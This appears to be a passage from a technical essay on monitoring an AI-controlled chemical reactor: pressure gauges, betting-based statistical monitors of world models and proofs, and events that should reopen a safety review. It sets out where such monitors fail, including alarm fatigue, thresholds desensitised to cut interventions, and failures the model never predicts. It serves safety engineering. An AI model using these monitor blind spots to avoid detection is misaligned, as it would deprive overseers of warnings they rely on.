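The alarm threshold is above the 2 bar limit because an alarm at the limit would come too late. If the gauge and the backup together caught 99 in 100 pressure drops in time, the risk added for a false assumption would fall from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵. But switching to the old controller helps only if the AI caused the drop, because a burst pipe would leave the old controller without water too. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a backup for a self-driving car that has a smaller specification to meet and makes weaker assumptions about its surroundings. A similar backup for the reactor might close the catalyst valve and cool the reactor from a reserve tank, which doesn't depend on the water main.

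Monitors can also fail. The gauge could stick, or the threshold could be wrong. Operators could get so many alerts that they stop responding or make the alarm less sensitive. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that making alarms harder to trigger just to reduce interventions can hide declining safety. It also notes that the guarantee doesn't cover a sudden change beyond the assumed limits.

Engineers who have never thought of the main won't put a gauge on it, but they could still check whether the world model's predictions keep coming true. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does this by placing imaginary bets against the model. The monitor starts with one unit of money and bets on what will happen next, on terms that give it no expected profit if the model is right. If the money grows to 20 units,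 the monitor raises an alarm. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however long the system runs.

In one of their examples, an agent moves along a line of 13 cells. The model allows an intended move to succeed 65% to 85% of the time, but it omits a wind that makes moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left 55%. When the agent mostly tries to go left, a monitor given the wind's effect in advance would take about 130 steps to raise an alarm. A monitor that had to learn the effect, but could use the agent's position, took about 350 steps, and one that learned about each cell separately took about 2,100. Another monitor, which tracked only the probability the model had assigned to each outcome, took about 1,200. When the agent chose left and right equally often, this last monitor could not detect the wind, because the errors cancelled out.

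Kurečka and colleagues also tested monitors on a wider set of problems, in runs of 10,000 steps. Their general-purpose monitor missed 5.0% of the runs in which an ideal monitor, which knew the true environment, raised an alarm. Two monitors based on earlier methods missed 15.8% and 21.5%.

Whether such delays are acceptable depends on the length of a step. If the reactor's monitor checked the flow once a second, 350 steps would take about six minutes, but the reactor could overheat in four. If it checked once a batch, 350 steps would take three and a half years. This kind of monitoring is better for finding a small, persistent error than for stopping a sudden accident.

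A more basic limit is that the monitor can check only what the model predicts. It would detect low pressure that reduced the reactor's water supply, because less water would arrive than the model predicted. But if the care home's sprinklers lost pressure while the reactor still got its water, the model would still predict the reactor's temperature correctly, and the monitor would miss the failure.

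*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for monitoring the proof instead of the whole model. The method applies to proofs that use a measure of progress or safety whose average change at each step must stay below a set limit. In the paper's example, a robot moves toward a target but slips backward one step in four, so on average it gets closer. On a slope that the proof did not allow for, it slips more often. The monitor uses a betting-based statistical test to check whether the robot is still making the required average progress, and raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that it isn't.

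This is worth checking, because a model can be wrong in ways that don't affect the proof. But the check doesn't help the care home, because the proof covered only the reactor.

Delgrange proposes verifying an AI continuously as it learns. When the safety margin gets too small, the verifier could reject an update or have the AI collect more data. This is a research agenda that has not yet been tested as a system.

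### Decide what will reopen the boundary

Some changes happen too slowly to set off an alarm, or happen on paper before they affect any gauge. The European railway rules and the US military standard handle these by requiring engineers to reassess a system after certain changes. The record of what a world model excludes can serve the same purpose if it lists the events that should prompt a review.

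Leveson applied this idea to safety assumptions in *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators*. The indicators are warnings that an assumption is becoming more vulnerable. Leveson recommends choosing them by whether a failure is plausible rather than how likely it is, because people's judgements of likelihood are often biased.

Slides published by the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) give an example from aviation. Designers might assume that trained pilots will notice low airspeed. A stall warning in flight indicates that this assumption may be failing. The slides also describe "shaping actions", such as interlocks, which prevent an assumption from failing. "Signposts", such as new construction, are changes that should prompt people to reassess it. At the reactor, a mechanical limiter on the valve would be a shaping action. Signposts could include a new customer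 on the main, a larger valve or a retrained AI.

The table compares what the different checks could detect at the reactor.

| What happens | A gauge on the main | A monitor that compares the plant's readings with the model | Events that reopen the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pipe bursts and the supply drops within minutes | Detects it quickly | Detects it after enough readings, perhaps too late | Too slow to help that day, but should prompt a review |
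| The AI's bursts lower the pressure at the care home | Detects it if the gauge is close enough | Misses it while the reactor gets its water | Catches it beforehand if a new pattern of water use is on the list |
| A housing estate connects to the main | Detects it once the pressure falls | Misses it until the plant's own supply suffers | Catches it beforehand if somebody tells the plant |

The second row is a reason to add some general events to the list, since engineers who don't know about the care home can't list a change there. They could reopen the boundary whenever the AI does something the old controller never did, a neighbour complains, or an alarm goes off that nobody can explain. A burst of 30 litres a second would meet the first condition on the AI's first day.

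Each review costs money and may stop the AI for weeks, so the company has a reason to keep the list short or to decide that a change doesn't count. Somebody who doesn't lose money when the AI stops should make that decision. The plant also needs an agreement with the water company, which will know about the housing estate long before the plant does but has no reason to mention it unless asked.
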